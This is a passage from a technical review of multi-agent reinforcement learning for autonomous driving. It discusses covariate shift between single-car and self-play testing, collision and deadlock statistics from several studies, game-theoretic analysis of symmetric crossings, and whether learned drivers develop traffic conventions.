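where D is the share of driving that would have to move from some situations to others to turn ρ₁ into ρₙ. In the example D is 4.9%. A test with one learned driver cannot measure D, because it never samples from ρₙ.

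Statisticians call this kind of difference between training and test inputs covariate shift. In traffic, the shift can cause driving errors that shift the inputs further. For example, one car brakes late, which puts the car behind it in an unfamiliar position. That car reacts badly, and the next car must then respond to two cars behaving unusually. Bhattacharyya and colleagues argue that small errors by one vehicle can destabilise its neighbours in this way until many cars in the scene fail.

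The formula uses the same e(s) in both lines, so it leaves out a second effect. Using the same e(s) is reasonable for a policy trained by imitation, because a mistake then means doing something a human would not have done. For a policy trained by reward, whether an action such as nosing into a junction is a mistake depends on how the other drivers respond. The error of such a policy can therefore rise among other learned drivers even in situations that look familiar.

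### From one controlled car to a hundred

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested for covariate shift directly. They trained their policies by generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), using 45 minutes of recordings from each of two American highways. In this method, a second network, the critic, learns to distinguish recorded human driving from the policy's driving, and its output serves as the policy's reward.

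Some policies were trained to control a single car while every other car replayed its recording. The rest were trained with parameter-sharing GAIL (PS-GAIL), in which one shared network drives many cars. PS-GAIL training added ten controlled cars every 200 rounds and used 100 in the final phase. Both kinds of policy had the same number of rounds and the same amount of experience per round, so PS-GAIL did not get more practice.

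The test used three policies of each kind and 10,000 runs of up to 20 seconds, with the policy driving 100 cars. The policies trained in one car strayed further from the recorded human positions and speeds than the PS-GAIL policies did, and the difference grew with time. They also had more collisions, braked hard more often and spent more time off the road. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also varied the number of controlled cars while the rest followed their recorded paths. As that number grew, error rose rapidly for the policies trained in one car and much more slowly for the PS-GAIL policies.

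That last experiment measures error as distance from the recorded trajectories, which is not the same as failure. Even a perfect imitator of human driving would drift from its recording once its neighbours stopped following theirs. Part of the rise in both curves therefore does not reflect bad driving, and the relevant evidence is the gap between the curves.

In a 2026 comparison, Cornelisse and colleagues reported collision rates for SMART, a traffic model that learns by imitation to predict each vehicle's next movement. They tested it after training it on different amounts of human driving.

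| Human driving used for training | Collision rate, one SMART car among replayed cars | Collision rate, SMART driving every car |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 32.0% | 11.9% |
| 30 minutes | 17.9% | 9.5% |
| 3 hours | 11.4% | 8.0% |
| 30 hours | 6.8% | 7.7% |
| 52 days | 4.4% | 6.1% |

The collision rates in the two columns are not strictly comparable, because the replay test always controls the car that made the recording, while the other test averages over every car in the scene, including those that meet little traffic. The trends are more informative. As the training data increased from 10 minutes to 30 hours, the learned driver's collision rate fell by almost four fifths when the other cars were replayed, but by only about a third when they were copies of it. This is what one would expect if more recordings mainly reduce mistakes in the situations that human drivers create.

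Cornelisse and colleagues' policy trained on 52 days of data had an overall collision rate of 6.1% among copies of itself and 4.4% among replayed cars. Their own comparison, 6% against 1.6%, makes the gap look much larger because the 1.6% counts only at-fault collisions. Their policies trained by reinforcement learning against replayed cars also did worse among copies. These results agree with the 2018 study on the direction of the effect but can't confirm its size, because the measures differ.

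### Two trials at intersections

Two smaller studies compare one learned driver with several at a crossing, both using reinforcement learning, and each is easy to overread.

Samak and Samak (2021) describe a simulated four-way intersection in *AutoDRIVE*, a student project report. In one trial, a single car learned to cross while three others followed a simple fixed rule. The learner crossed safely almost every time. In the other trial, all four cars learned at once. Their chance of success was low, especially the chance that all four would cross safely in the same attempt, even though they trained for 2.5 million steps instead of one million.

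However, Samak and Samak trained a separate policy for each trial. Their result therefore shows that the task with four learners was harder, but not what happens when a policy trained in one setting is used in the other. The trial with one learner was also nearly deterministic, because all the cars restarted together. And the cars drove at a fixed throttle and could only steer left, right or straight ahead, so no car could slow down to let another pass.

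Gujgiczer and Szabó (2026) did move a policy between settings, in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning-based Control in a Yield-sign Controlled Intersection*. Their policy chose only whether to speed up, slow down or hold its speed. They trained it in highway-env with a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action and picks the action with the highest value. During training it drove the only learning car among IDM cars. They then put it in control of all four cars at the crossing. They also trained further policies jointly in four cars, first with DQN and later with PPO. Each test had 100 episodes. The last column of the table shows the average number of cars that reached their goal, converted to a share.

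| Policy | Other cars in the test | Episodes without a collision | Cars reaching their goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, trained alone | IDM | 55% | 55% |
| The same policy | three copies | 12% | 46% |
| DQN, trained jointly | three copies | 17% | 55% |
| PPO, trained jointly, first version | three copies | 62% | 51% |
| PPO, trained jointly in stages | three copies | 81% | 79% |

Most of the fall from 55% to 12% comes from counting scenes instead of cars. An episode is a success only if every learned driver avoids a collision, whether there is one or four. If each car independently had a 55% chance, all four would succeed in 0.55⁴, or 9%, of episodes, slightly less than the observed 12%. Counted per car, the share that reached its goal fell from 55% to 46%, and the 55% figure, based on 100 episodes, has a margin of error of about ten points either way. So this experiment is weak evidence that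 the policy drove worse among copies of itself.

The policy was poor to begin with. It had learned to accelerate through the junction as fast as it could, and in some episodes it got through only because the IDM cars adjusted their speed. Joint training with DQN hardly helped. Gujgiczer and Szabó suspect that the reward was the cause, because it gave as much for each step at high speed as for reaching the goal.

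The first PPO policy shows why collision counts should be reported with goal rates. It avoided collisions in far more episodes than the jointly trained DQN, but slightly fewer cars reached their goals, because some had learned not to enter the intersection. The staged version was clearly better on both measures, but it also had a different reward and a larger network, so joint training alone may not explain the improvement.

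### Does training with several learned drivers help?

If performance depends mainly on the situations a policy meets, a policy trained with several learned drivers should do better when it meets several in a test. Most recent comparisons suggest that it does. In *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), one policy learned alone among IDM cars and another learned jointly with the cars around it. Both were then tested with the same three kinds of surrounding driver. The jointly trained policy had lower collision rates and accelerated more gently. This design is fairer than testing each policy only in the kind of traffic it trained in.

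*HAD-Gen* (2025) reports larger differences. Its "normal" driver reached the goal in 63.8% of cases after training against log replay and in 91.0% after training with control of every car in the scene. For its "cautious" driver, the collision rate fell from 14.2% to 3.2% and the off-road rate fell from 22.0% to 11.6%. Because a car can leave the road without interacting with other cars, part of the benefit probably came from the greater amount and variety of experience that many controlled cars supply.

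*DriveZero* found that self-play had no consistent advantage across six evaluations over training with control of one car. The self-play run had twice as many updates (4,800 against 2,400) but a quarter as many simulated scenes running in parallel, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the traffic.

Results can also depend on how far into a run they are measured. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compared training among replayed cars with training among reactive ones, and counted collisions over six-second runs. Training among reactive cars reduced collisions in the first second by more than 23%. Between the fourth and sixth seconds, training among replayed cars gave better results, especially when the policy revised its plan most often. An equal mixture of both was the most reliable. Learned reactive cars can drift into odd behaviour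 over time, and the replayed half of the mixture keeps part of the traffic realistic.

### What a clean record still allows

Rare failures add up when cars meet often. Suppose each encounter between two learned drivers has a 0.5% chance of ending in a crash, and a busy scene contains 20 encounters. If the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one crash is:

```
1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰  =  1 − 0.905  =  9.5%
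```

A policy that succeeds in 99.5% of encounters would thus have a crash in almost one busy scene in ten.

Independence is a strong assumption. Copies of one policy share their weaknesses, so crashes tend to cluster where the policy is weak. Suppose the chance of a crash is 5% per encounter at one junction in ten and zero at the rest. The average is still 0.5%, but a scene with 20 encounters at a single junction now has a crash with probability 0.1 × (1 − 0.95²⁰), or 6.4%. Other kinds of dependence raise the risk. A wreck in the junction forces the following cars to brake or swerve, which makes them more likely to crash, so the 0.5% no longer holds for later encounters.

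Tests also need many runs to reveal rare failures. If a policy's failure rate is p, it passes 1,000 independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence:

```
(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05     →     p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.3%
```

If a driver completes every test run without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of runs. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. If 1,000 runs with one encounter each produce no crashes, the crash rate could still be as high as 0.3% per encounter, which would mean a crash in nearly 6% of scenes with 20 independent encounters.

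Repeated runs of the same scene provide less information than the same number of runs on different scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues ran each of their 200 difficult scenes ten times, for 2,000 runs in total. They report an at-fault rate of 4.9% with a margin of ±0.5 points, which is the standard error for 2,000 independent runs. If the outcome depended entirely on the scene, there would be only 200 independent results, and the standard error would be 1.5 points. The actual standard error is presumably between these two values.

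Even a thousand fully independent clean runs among replayed cars limit only error₁, and leave errorₙ as open as before.

### Rewinding a crash

A collision count does not show whether the tested car could have avoided the crashes. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) propose a way to check this in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*. They rewind the simulation to two seconds before a crash, change how the tested car drives, and run it again. Unlike in log replay, the other cars' policies also run again, so those cars can respond to the change.

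To check whether a crash was avoidable, the researchers first keep the tested driver and search up to 100 combinations of its settings, such as the width of the area it watches. If none of them prevents the crash, they substitute a different driver, which evaluates 30 random actions at each step and takes the one with the lowest predicted crash risk. They classify the crash as unavoidable if that driver can't prevent it either.

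The tested driver was an IDM variant adapted to intersections, and the other two cars followed policies trained by reinforcement learning. Nishiyama and colleagues prepared 50 such policies that drove in diverse ways and another 50 that drove alike. They ran each set against the tested driver 15,000 times per scene.

| Scene | Other drivers | Crashes | Avoidable with other settings | Avoidable only with the substitute driver | Unavoidable |
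|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns across | similar | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Oncoming car turns across | diverse | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Crossing paths | similar | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Crossing paths | diverse | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

At the crossing, the same tested driver crashed ten times as often among diverse drivers as among similar ones. A developer who tested with only the similar set would have seen 12 avoidable crashes there instead of 155. One avoidable crash exposed a defect in how the tested car monitored the road. When the car ahead stopped suddenly in a bend, the tested car braked but then accelerated into it, because the stopped car was no longer in the monitored area. Monitoring a wider area would have prevented this crash, though it might cause needless braking elsewhere.

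"Unavoidable" here means only that neither change worked. In some of these crashes, another car had left its course and driven straight at the tested one. The tested car had a top speed of 2 m/s and could brake at 1 m/s², so it always had time to stop within the two seconds. In the other unavoidable crashes, either stopping would not have helped or the search missed a way out. The two-second window also matters, especially at road speeds, where a car that enters a blind junction too fast may have no escape left two seconds before the impact, although slowing down four seconds before it would have been enough.

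Even if the tested car could have avoided a crash, the other driver may have been able to avoid it too, so the crash is not necessarily the tested car's fault. Nishiyama and colleagues changed only the tested car, but with two learned drivers we can rewind the crash and change each driver in turn. If only a change to the first car prevents the crash, that car's driving is the natural place to look for the defect. If a change to either car is enough, the failure lies in how their choices combined. Making both changes at once may not solve the problem, because two cars that brake for each other avoid the crash but may end up in a deadlock, which a collision rate doesn't record.

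## Why do identical drivers both go or both wait?

Suppose two learned drivers reach an unmarked crossing at the same moment, on roads that meet at right angles. Each can go or wait. If one goes while the other waits, both get through with little delay. If both wait, they lose time, and if both go, they crash. The table gives a payoff for each outcome, with car 1's payoff first.

| | Car 2 goes | Car 2 waits |
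|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 goes** | −10, −10 | 1, 0 |
| **Car 1 waits** | 0, 1 | −1, −1 |

This is a version of the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. According to the survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers often model intersections without signals as this kind of conflict over who goes first.

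### The equilibria of the crossing game

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. In the crossing's two obvious equilibria, one car goes and the other waits. If the waiting car went instead, its payoff would fall from 0 to −10, and if the going car waited instead, its payoff would fall from 1 to −1. But both equilibria require the cars to take different roles, and nothing in the table determines which car goes.

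A third equilibrium treats the cars alike. Let each car go with probability p. The average payoffs are then:

```
going    =  −10·p + 1·(1 − p)  =  1 − 11p
waiting  =    0·p − 1·(1 − p)  =  p − 1
```

A car will choose randomly between going and waiting only if both actions have the same expected reward. Setting 1 − 11p equal to p − 1 gives p = 1/6, the probability that each car goes. Both cars then go, and crash, in 1/36 of trials, or 2.8%. Both wait in 25/36, or 69.4%, and they cross smoothly in the remaining 27.8%.

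If a shared network cannot tell the two cars apart, self-play pushes it towards making each car go in one trial in six. Going earns more reward than waiting when the cars go less often than that, and less reward when they go more often.

Each car earns −0.83 on average in this equilibrium, whereas two cars with settled roles would average 0.5. Almost all of this loss comes from miscoordination rather than selfishness. If the designer rewarded each car for the sum of both payoffs, the best common probability would be 1/8, and the average payoff would still be −0.81.

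A designer might respond to these crashes by raising the penalty for them. With a crash penalty of C, the same calculation gives p = 2 / (C + 2). At C = 100, each car goes with probability 1/51. Crashes fall to 0.04% of trials, but both cars now wait in 96%, and fewer than 4% end in a smooth crossing. If the cars keep waiting for each other, they are in a deadlock. Sisask and colleagues saw such standoffs when their car pulled out to pass another and met oncoming traffic.

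Testing one car at a time doesn't show whether identical drivers will both go or both wait. At an empty crossing, a car earns 1 every time by going, and it does equally well against a car replayed from a recording in which the human driver waited. A policy that always goes therefore has a perfect record alone, even though two copies of it would crash every time they met. A policy that waits for other cars but drives through an empty crossing also has a perfect record alone.

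### Why copies choose the same action

A deterministic policy returns the same action for the same observation, so two cars that run the same policy and receive identical observations will both go or both wait, however long the policy has trained. This can happen when two cars meet head-on on a narrow street, because each sees the other straight ahead at the same distance and speed.

When two cars meet at a right-angled crossing, their observations are mirror images, with one car seeing the other on its right and the other seeing the first on its left. A policy can use this difference to decide who goes, but not if its observations contain only distance and closing speed, which don't show which side the other car is on. A designer can also accidentally prevent the policy from using the difference, for instance by adding a mirrored copy of every scene to the training data. The network then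 learns to respond to a mirrored scene with reversed steering but the same acceleration, so both cars brake or both accelerate.

Exact ties are rare, but near-ties cause similar trouble because a network's output usually changes gradually with its input. If one car is a centimetre closer to the crossing, the two cars' probabilities of going will be almost the same unless training has produced a sharp switch at that point.

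Fu and colleagues (2022) proved a related result for a simpler game, called XOR, in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Two players each pick one of two actions, and both earn 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. A shared policy that picks the first action with probability p succeeds with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. Fu and colleagues showed that training a shared policy cannot reach the optimum, whereas training a separate policy for each player can.

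In the crossing game, two cars with separate policies can also learn that one goes and the other waits. If car 2 goes slightly more often than one time in six, waiting becomes the better choice for car 1. Car 1 then waits more, which makes going more rewarding for car 2, and the difference grows until car 2 always goes. But each network has then learned a fixed role, so two cars that both use the "go" network will crash.

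### What can break the tie

Drivers can use several kinds of information to choose different roles.

| What the cars use | Possible rule | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival order | The first to arrive goes | They arrive together or judge the order differently |
| Side | The car on the right goes | They meet head-on, or four cars arrive at once |
| Random choice | Each goes with some probability | Both draw the same action |
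| Memory of the last attempt | Whoever waited last time goes now | Both did the same thing last time |
| Signals | The car that flashes its lights gives way | Both flash |

The sensible rule of yielding to the car on the right can fail when traffic gets denser. With four cars, each has another on its right and waits for it, so none of them moves. The scene looks the same after a quarter turn, so all four cars receive the same observation, and a deterministic shared policy gives them all the same action.

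Identical cars can break a tie by choosing at random, but if they choose independently, they often make the same choice. They do much better if they can compare their random numbers. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) gave all agents the same network and had each agent draw and broadcast a random number at every step. Each agent then ignores those with lower numbers, so the agent with the highest number acts without regard to the others, while the one with the lowest takes all of them into account. In the XOR game this method succeeded every time, while ordinary shared policies levelled off at a success rate of about one half. Patil and colleagues trace the need for randomness to Angluin's 1980 proof that identical, anonymous processors cannot break a symmetry deterministically.

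At the crossing, the car with the higher number could go and the other could wait. Neither would gain by disobeying, since going when the other car goes carries a penalty of 10. The method needs a radio link. After training with two agents and three possible actions, it also failed when three agents had to choose three different actions.

A communication channel doesn't guarantee success. Santara, Rudra and colleagues (2020) used the driving simulator *MADRaS* to train two cars with PPO to pass through a gap between parked cars that was wide enough for only one at a time. Each car received the other's action at every step. Both got through in 83.3% of cases over 100 test episodes, so about one attempt in six failed.

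Memory can only preserve a difference that already exists between the cars. If both waited last time and both follow the rule in the table, both go next time and crash.

### What changes when the cars can try again

If two cars with the same deterministic policy start in symmetric positions, they take the same action and are still in symmetric positions at the next step. This repeats for the rest of the episode, so choosing many times as they approach the crossing doesn't by itself stop them from both going or both waiting.

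A policy trained with PPO returns probabilities, and the simulator draws an action from them at random. At test time, the tester may instead always take the most probable action, which removes this randomness. A policy that goes with probability 1/6 then waits at every step, and two copies of it never move.

If the actions remain random, repetition turns a permanent standoff into a delay. Suppose two cars that both wait lose 1 and then face the same choice again, as many times as it takes. Let V be a car's average payoff from the whole encounter. Going still pays 1 − 11p, and waiting now pays (1 − p)(V − 1), because a standoff leads to another round. At equilibrium both equal V:

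```
V  =  1 − 11p  =  (1 − p)(V − 1)     →     11p² = 1     →     p = 0.30
```

For a crash penalty of C, the probability of going in each round is 1 / √(C + 1).

| | One attempt, penalty 10 | One attempt, penalty 100 | Repeated, penalty 10 | Repeated, penalty 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a car goes in each round | 16.7% | 2.0% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| Encounter ends in a crash | 2.8% | 0.04% | 17.8% | 5.2% |
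| Encounter ends in a smooth crossing | 27.8% | 3.8% | 82.2% | 94.8% |
| Both cars are left waiting | 69.4% | 96.1% | 0% | 0% |

Repetition ends the deadlock but makes crashes far more common, partly because the cars get more chances to collide. A standoff also now carries an effective penalty above 1, since it leads to another risky round, and this makes going more attractive. A harsher crash penalty still reduces crashes but lengthens waits. The average encounter takes about two rounds with a crash penalty of 10 and more than five with a penalty of 100.

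This calculation leaves out the fact that drivers can see each other's movements between choices. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, included that in a model now known as Sequential Chicken. Two road users approach a crossing point along rows of squares. On each turn both choose at the same time whether to advance one square or two. If they are y and x squares away, the value of their position depends on the four positions they could reach next:

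```
V(y, x)  =  equilibrium value of   [ V(y−1, x−1)   V(y−1, x−2) ]
                                   [ V(y−2, x−1)   V(y−2, x−2) ]
```

One can solve this by working backwards from the crossing point. In the solution that *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) describes, two evenly matched players choose at random, and each one's chance of slowing down on a given turn rises towards one half as they get closer. Once one player slows down and the other doesn't, the other is visibly ahead and passes first, so they no longer need to choose at random. The players don't need to remember who slowed down, because their positions show it.

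A small chance remains that neither slows down in time. In this model, removing that chance would give the other side an advantage, because a driver who knows that a car always yields will always go. Soni and Fox describe the result for automated vehicles as the freezing robot problem, in which pedestrians learn that they can step out in front of the vehicle and it makes little progress. The model cannot represent a true deadlock because its players can slow down but never stop.

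Soni and Fox tested the model with 27 volunteers, each of whom crossed the path of a small self-driving vehicle 20 times. The volunteers became more likely to yield as they approached the crossing point, and the pattern closely matched the model. But the best fit implied that avoiding a "crash" was worth only three seconds of delay to them. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s and a safety operator could stop it, so people may have been protecting their personal space rather than avoiding injury. The experiment supports the model's account of when people yield, but it is weak evidence of the risks they would take with a car at normal speed.

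### Crossing paths in Nocturne

The Nocturne experiments of 2022 gave early evidence that learned drivers have trouble when they must take turns. Vinitsky and colleagues trained a shared policy and tested it in 200 unfamiliar scenes, where 71.7% of the cars reached their goals and 20.3% collided. The remaining 8% must have run out of time. Some of these may have been deadlocked, but others may just have been slow.

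To find out where the policy failed, Vinitsky and colleagues counted how often each vehicle's recorded human trajectory, drawn as a line on the map, crossed those of other vehicles. Only about a quarter of the vehicles had at least one crossing, so the overall averages mostly describe cars that had little to negotiate. As the number of crossings rose from zero to three or more, the goal rate fell steeply and the collision rate rose sharply. In videos of the failures, many also occurred where a car had to wait for another or merge.

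The crossing count is a rough measure of interaction. Two cars that turn left from opposite directions may have to watch each other closely even though their paths never cross, so the count misses them. It may also include a car that is only following another, because their nearly identical lines can cross by accident. The count also ignores timing, so two cars can count as interacting even if they passed the same point several seconds apart.

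Cars with many crossings also tend to be in places that are hard to drive for other reasons, such as junctions with sharp turns. The collision rate includes contact with road edges, so some of the decline would probably remain without the other cars. Running the same routes on empty roads would show how much.

Pairing Nocturne's policies with partners from other training runs made no clear difference, perhaps because the cars failed too often in close encounters for incompatible habits to matter. Later policies reach far more of their goals than Nocturne's did.

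### Two cars in a narrow street

*Learning to Robustly Negotiate Bi-Directional Lane Usage in High-Conflict Driving Scenarios* (Killing, Villaflor and Dolan, 2021) studies two cars that cannot communicate, neither of which has priority. They drive towards each other along a street with six to eight parked cars on each side. Only one can pass between the parked cars at a time, so the other has to pull into a gap.

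The policy chooses whether to drive on in the shared lane at 8 m/s, pull over to the right, or stop in the shared lane, and a conventional controller handles the steering and throttle. Each car makes a new choice after a random interval of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so neither can predict when the other will next choose. The policy cannot pull over to the left, so the designers have already settled which side each car should use, and the cars only have to settle who goes first.

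Each car has a cooperativeness setting c between 0 and 0.5, which it knows but the other car does not. When the cars are less than 80 metres apart, each earns a reward at every step:

```
reward  =  [ (1 − c) · own speed  +  c · other car's speed ] / 10
```

If car 1 drives at 8 m/s while car 2 stands still, car 1 earns 0.8 per step at c = 0 and 0.4 at c = 0.5. If the roles are reversed, car 1 earns nothing at c = 0 and 0.4 at c = 0.5. A fully cooperative car (c = 0.5) therefore earns the same whichever car goes first, but less if both stand still. A car gains 8 points for getting through, loses 3 for running out of time, and loses 3 or its speed in m/s, whichever is greater, for a collision.

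Killing and colleagues trained the policy by self-play with random settings. During training, a second network, which estimated the value of each action, also received the other car's cooperativeness, steering and acceleration. The policy never received this information, either in training or in the test.

Two rule-based drivers served as comparisons. The first pulls into the next free gap once the other car comes within 90 metres. The second predicts how far both cars can travel and heads for the furthest gap it can reach without a collision. A third comparison was a policy trained with DQN, which had no second network with extra information.

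| Driver in both cars | Successful passes |
|---|---|
| Distance rule | 89.1% |
| Prediction rule | 96.4% |
| DQN | 97.3% |
| Killing and colleagues' method | 99.1% |

The figures for the learned drivers are averages over many trained policies, each scored at the cooperativeness setting that worked best against the full range of partners. The best policy reached 99.5% at c = 0.3. In the least favourable pairings, the method's success rate fell by about 5.5 points. The pass rate does not show whether crashes or timeouts were more common, because both count as failures.

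The rule-based drivers failed mostly in nearly symmetric streets, where both cars had the same options. The learned policy usually got through these streets even when both cars had the same cooperativeness. Killing and colleagues think it succeeded because it could observe the other car's movements in detail, whereas the rules used only coarse features of the scene.

The network receives several recent observations at once, so it can detect whether the other car is slowing down. In an interview with Tech Briefs, Killing said that this lets it implicitly estimate how cooperative the other driver is and choose the complementary action: go if the other car slows down, and wait if it keeps going. When both cars do this, a small difference grows quickly. One car slows slightly, the other speeds up in response, and the first then has more reason to stop.

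Something must still create the first difference between the drivers, and it could be the random decision times or the policy's own random choices. Killing and colleagues did not test a version with fixed decision times or without the earlier observations, so they did not measure how much estimating cooperativeness contributes. The higher success rate than DQN's does not isolate that contribution either, because the training methods differed in other ways.

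Estimating the other driver's cooperativeness helps most when the two cars differ. Killing told Tech Briefs that the hardest pairings were two aggressive cars and two passive ones. Two aggressive cars both drove into the narrow stretch, while two passive cars both hesitated. The cars could not reverse, though Killing said reversing might free cars that had become stuck.

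## Do drivers trained together invent the traffic rules that people use?

Two learned drivers can settle who goes first by watching each other move, as the cars in the narrow street did. People mostly rely on public rules instead. They stop at red lights, keep to one side of the road and give way at a painted line, even to drivers they have never met. A designer can write such rules into the reward, but wouldn't need to if cars trained together developed them on their own. In experiments, cars with unreliable sensors on crowded roads learned to use lights and lanes, but cars with perfect sensors ignored stop lines.

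### Lights and lanes in a 2020 experiment

In *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) trained one shared network to drive every car at intersections and on a highway. Each car had a simulated laser scanner that measured the distance to the nearest object along evenly spaced rays, up to 50 metres away. The researchers made the scanner unreliable by deleting a random share of the rays at every step. The network received the last five scans so that it could estimate how other cars were moving.

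Each car received a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and a penalty of 1 for leaving the road or hitting another car, whoever was at fault. Smaller penalties discouraged jerky control and slow progress. The reward had no term for lights, lanes or right of way.

The cars had little freedom to steer. In most experiments, they followed a fixed path and chose only their acceleration. In the lane experiments, a second network chose the curve each car would follow at the start of its trip, so the car could not change lanes later.

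Pal and colleagues report seven behaviours that resemble human road rules.

| Behaviour | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying traffic lights | Acceleration near the junction, and the signal each car saw on entering | Fewer violations with more cars and with more sensor noise |
| Keeping to lanes | Sideways distance from the middle of the road | Eight cars formed two lanes on the right; a few cars circled as at a roundabout |
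| First come, first served | Whether cars left the junction in order of arrival | 85% of the time |
| Signalling | Link between a car's heading and its one-bit message to the car behind | Stronger with more noise |
| Fast lanes | Sideways position of faster and slower cars on a highway | Faster cars on the right, slower cars on the left |
| Safe following distance | Whether a car had room to slow to the speed of the car ahead | 98.45%, against 99.56% for human drivers |
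| Care at crosswalks | Distance from pedestrians | Most cars stayed more than 6 metres away |

Some of these results are weaker evidence of a rule than they look. The safe distance is the square of the difference in speed, divided by twice the maximum braking rate. If a car doing 15 m/s follows one doing 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², it needs only 2.5 metres. At equal speeds it needs no gap, so almost any driver would meet this standard. The 85% figure for order of arrival also needs a baseline, because cars that reach a junction several seconds apart will usually leave in the same order without any rule. Drivers lost 1 point for hitting a pedestrian, so each had a reason to keep its distance from pedestrians even if no other driver did.

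The result for traffic lights is more convincing, because a car alone at a junction gains nothing by obeying the light. The network received the state of the light as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the reward did not specify which value meant stop. Pal and colleagues had to watch each trained policy drive to find out which value it treated as red. The cars had therefore developed a convention, but another training run could have produced the opposite one. The cars' highway convention did differ from the human one in countries that drive on the right, where faster traffic normally uses the left lane.

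### Why noise and crowding mattered

Pal and colleagues found that sensor noise and traffic density most influenced whether these rules appeared. A car that can see the whole junction can run a red light safely whenever the way is clear. If its scanner often misses other cars, the light helps it predict whether cross traffic is coming, provided that the cross traffic obeys the light too. In a crossing game, the light also gives the cars a way to settle who goes first, because it shows the two roads different values. Denser traffic makes the light more useful because it leaves fewer gaps for a car to cross on red.

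Lanes became more distinct when the scanner lost 25% or 50% of its rays, but training converged poorly at 75%. A rough calculation suggests why. If only one ray points at a distant car and 25% of rays are lost, the car is missing from all five scans with probability 0.25⁵, or 0.1%. This rises to 3% when 50% of rays are lost and 24% when 75% are lost. A driver that misses distant cars this often will have some crashes that no rule about lanes could prevent.

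Density had a similar effect on the learned pedestrians in *SHRED*. As their number rose from 64 to 1,024, they increasingly walked in groups heading the same way, although each was rewarded only for its own progress and safety. But they were compared with pedestrians frozen in random positions, so some of the alignment may come from pavements and crosswalks, which lead everyone in the same few directions.

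### Training on the map of Tartu

Sisask and colleagues looked for emergent rules in a much larger system, which they hope to use on real streets. Their map of Tartu has 436 km of lanes, including residential junctions where drivers give way to the right, roundabouts, and intersections with up to 16 incoming lanes. For each episode, the simulator picks a square 200 metres wide and places 32 vehicles in it, at least 15 metres apart and ranging in size from a bicycle to a bus. One in ten of the 32 starts parked. The simulator also adds up to 48 stationary vehicles at the roadside and some pedestrians who cross the road.

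Each car follows a route of up to eight waypoints and earns 0.25 for each one it reaches. A collision with another vehicle costs it

```
penalty  =  C · (1 + 0.1 · v)
```

where v is its speed in m/s and C is a random weight between 0 and 1. At 10 m/s, a car with C = 1 loses 2 points, as much as it earns from eight waypoints. A car with C = 0.05 loses 0.1, less than half a waypoint. The weights for leaving the road, crossing a red line, harsh acceleration and lane position are random too, an idea taken from Gigaflow. Each car observes its own weights but not those of the others.

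The way this set-up handles road signs and traffic lights affects which rules can emerge. The map marks stop signs and yield signs with the same "stop line". Yield signs are much more common in Tartu, so Sisask and colleagues did not penalise cars for driving across these lines. They did penalise crossing a red line at a traffic light, but they switched all the lights off in half of the episodes, and in the rest the lights changed at random times. They describe no link between the lights on crossing roads, so a green light probably did not indicate whether the cross traffic would stop. If so, cars had little reason to obey the lights apart from the penalty.

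Sisask and colleagues trained two networks. The first, Deep Sets, condenses all the nearby vehicles into one list of numbers by keeping the largest value of each feature, and has a memory of earlier steps. The second, a Transformer, compares every observed object with every other but uses only the current step. Each trained for 8–10 days on one graphics card, which gave Deep Sets 630 years of driving experience and the slower Transformer 57 years. For the tests, all the reward weights were at their maximum, so the policy drove in its most cautious style.

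### Stop lines and crosswalks

Sisask and colleagues staged 63 encounters at junctions and roundabouts to test whether the Transformer gives way as people do. One car approached on the main road and the other on a side road with a stop line. The cars would have collided if both had kept their speed.

None of the 63 runs had a collision, though this is still compatible with a collision rate of up to 4.6%, at 95% confidence. The car on the main road yielded in 59% of runs and the car behind the stop line in 41%, whereas the traffic code requires the car behind the stop line to yield every time. The policy doesn't clearly favour the side road either, since a fair coin tossed 63 times would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five.

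Sisask and colleagues then hid the stop lines from the cars and repeated all 63 encounters. The outcome changed in only one, where the car on the side road had gone first with the line visible and now gave way. The cars must therefore use something else to settle who goes first, such as small differences in position and speed or the shape of the junction. Mirroring each scene would show whether it matters which side the other car approaches from.

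The results of Pal and colleagues suggest that the stop line may have had no influence because the Tartu cars observed each other's exact positions and speeds, so they could coordinate without it. Another possible reason is that the cars received no penalty for crossing the line. Sisask and colleagues varied neither the sensor noise nor this penalty, so their experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

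The policy did much better at turning from the correct lane. In 128 scenarios where a car started in the wrong lane for its turn, it failed to change lanes in time only once. Turning from the correct lane probably requires no agreement among drivers, because each car already gets reward for following its route and keeping to the middle of a lane. However, the car changed lanes only one to three seconds before left turns, which leaves other drivers little time to react.

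At crosswalks, the car stopped for a pedestrian waiting at the roadside in 39% of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already crossing, the car stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and drove across in front in 15%. Sisask and colleagues count both stopping and passing behind as yielding, which gives 85%. Passing behind someone avoids a collision with little delay, so that figure mostly measures collision avoidance. The 39% is better evidence of whether the policy gives pedestrians priority, because a waiting pedestrian is not yet in the way.

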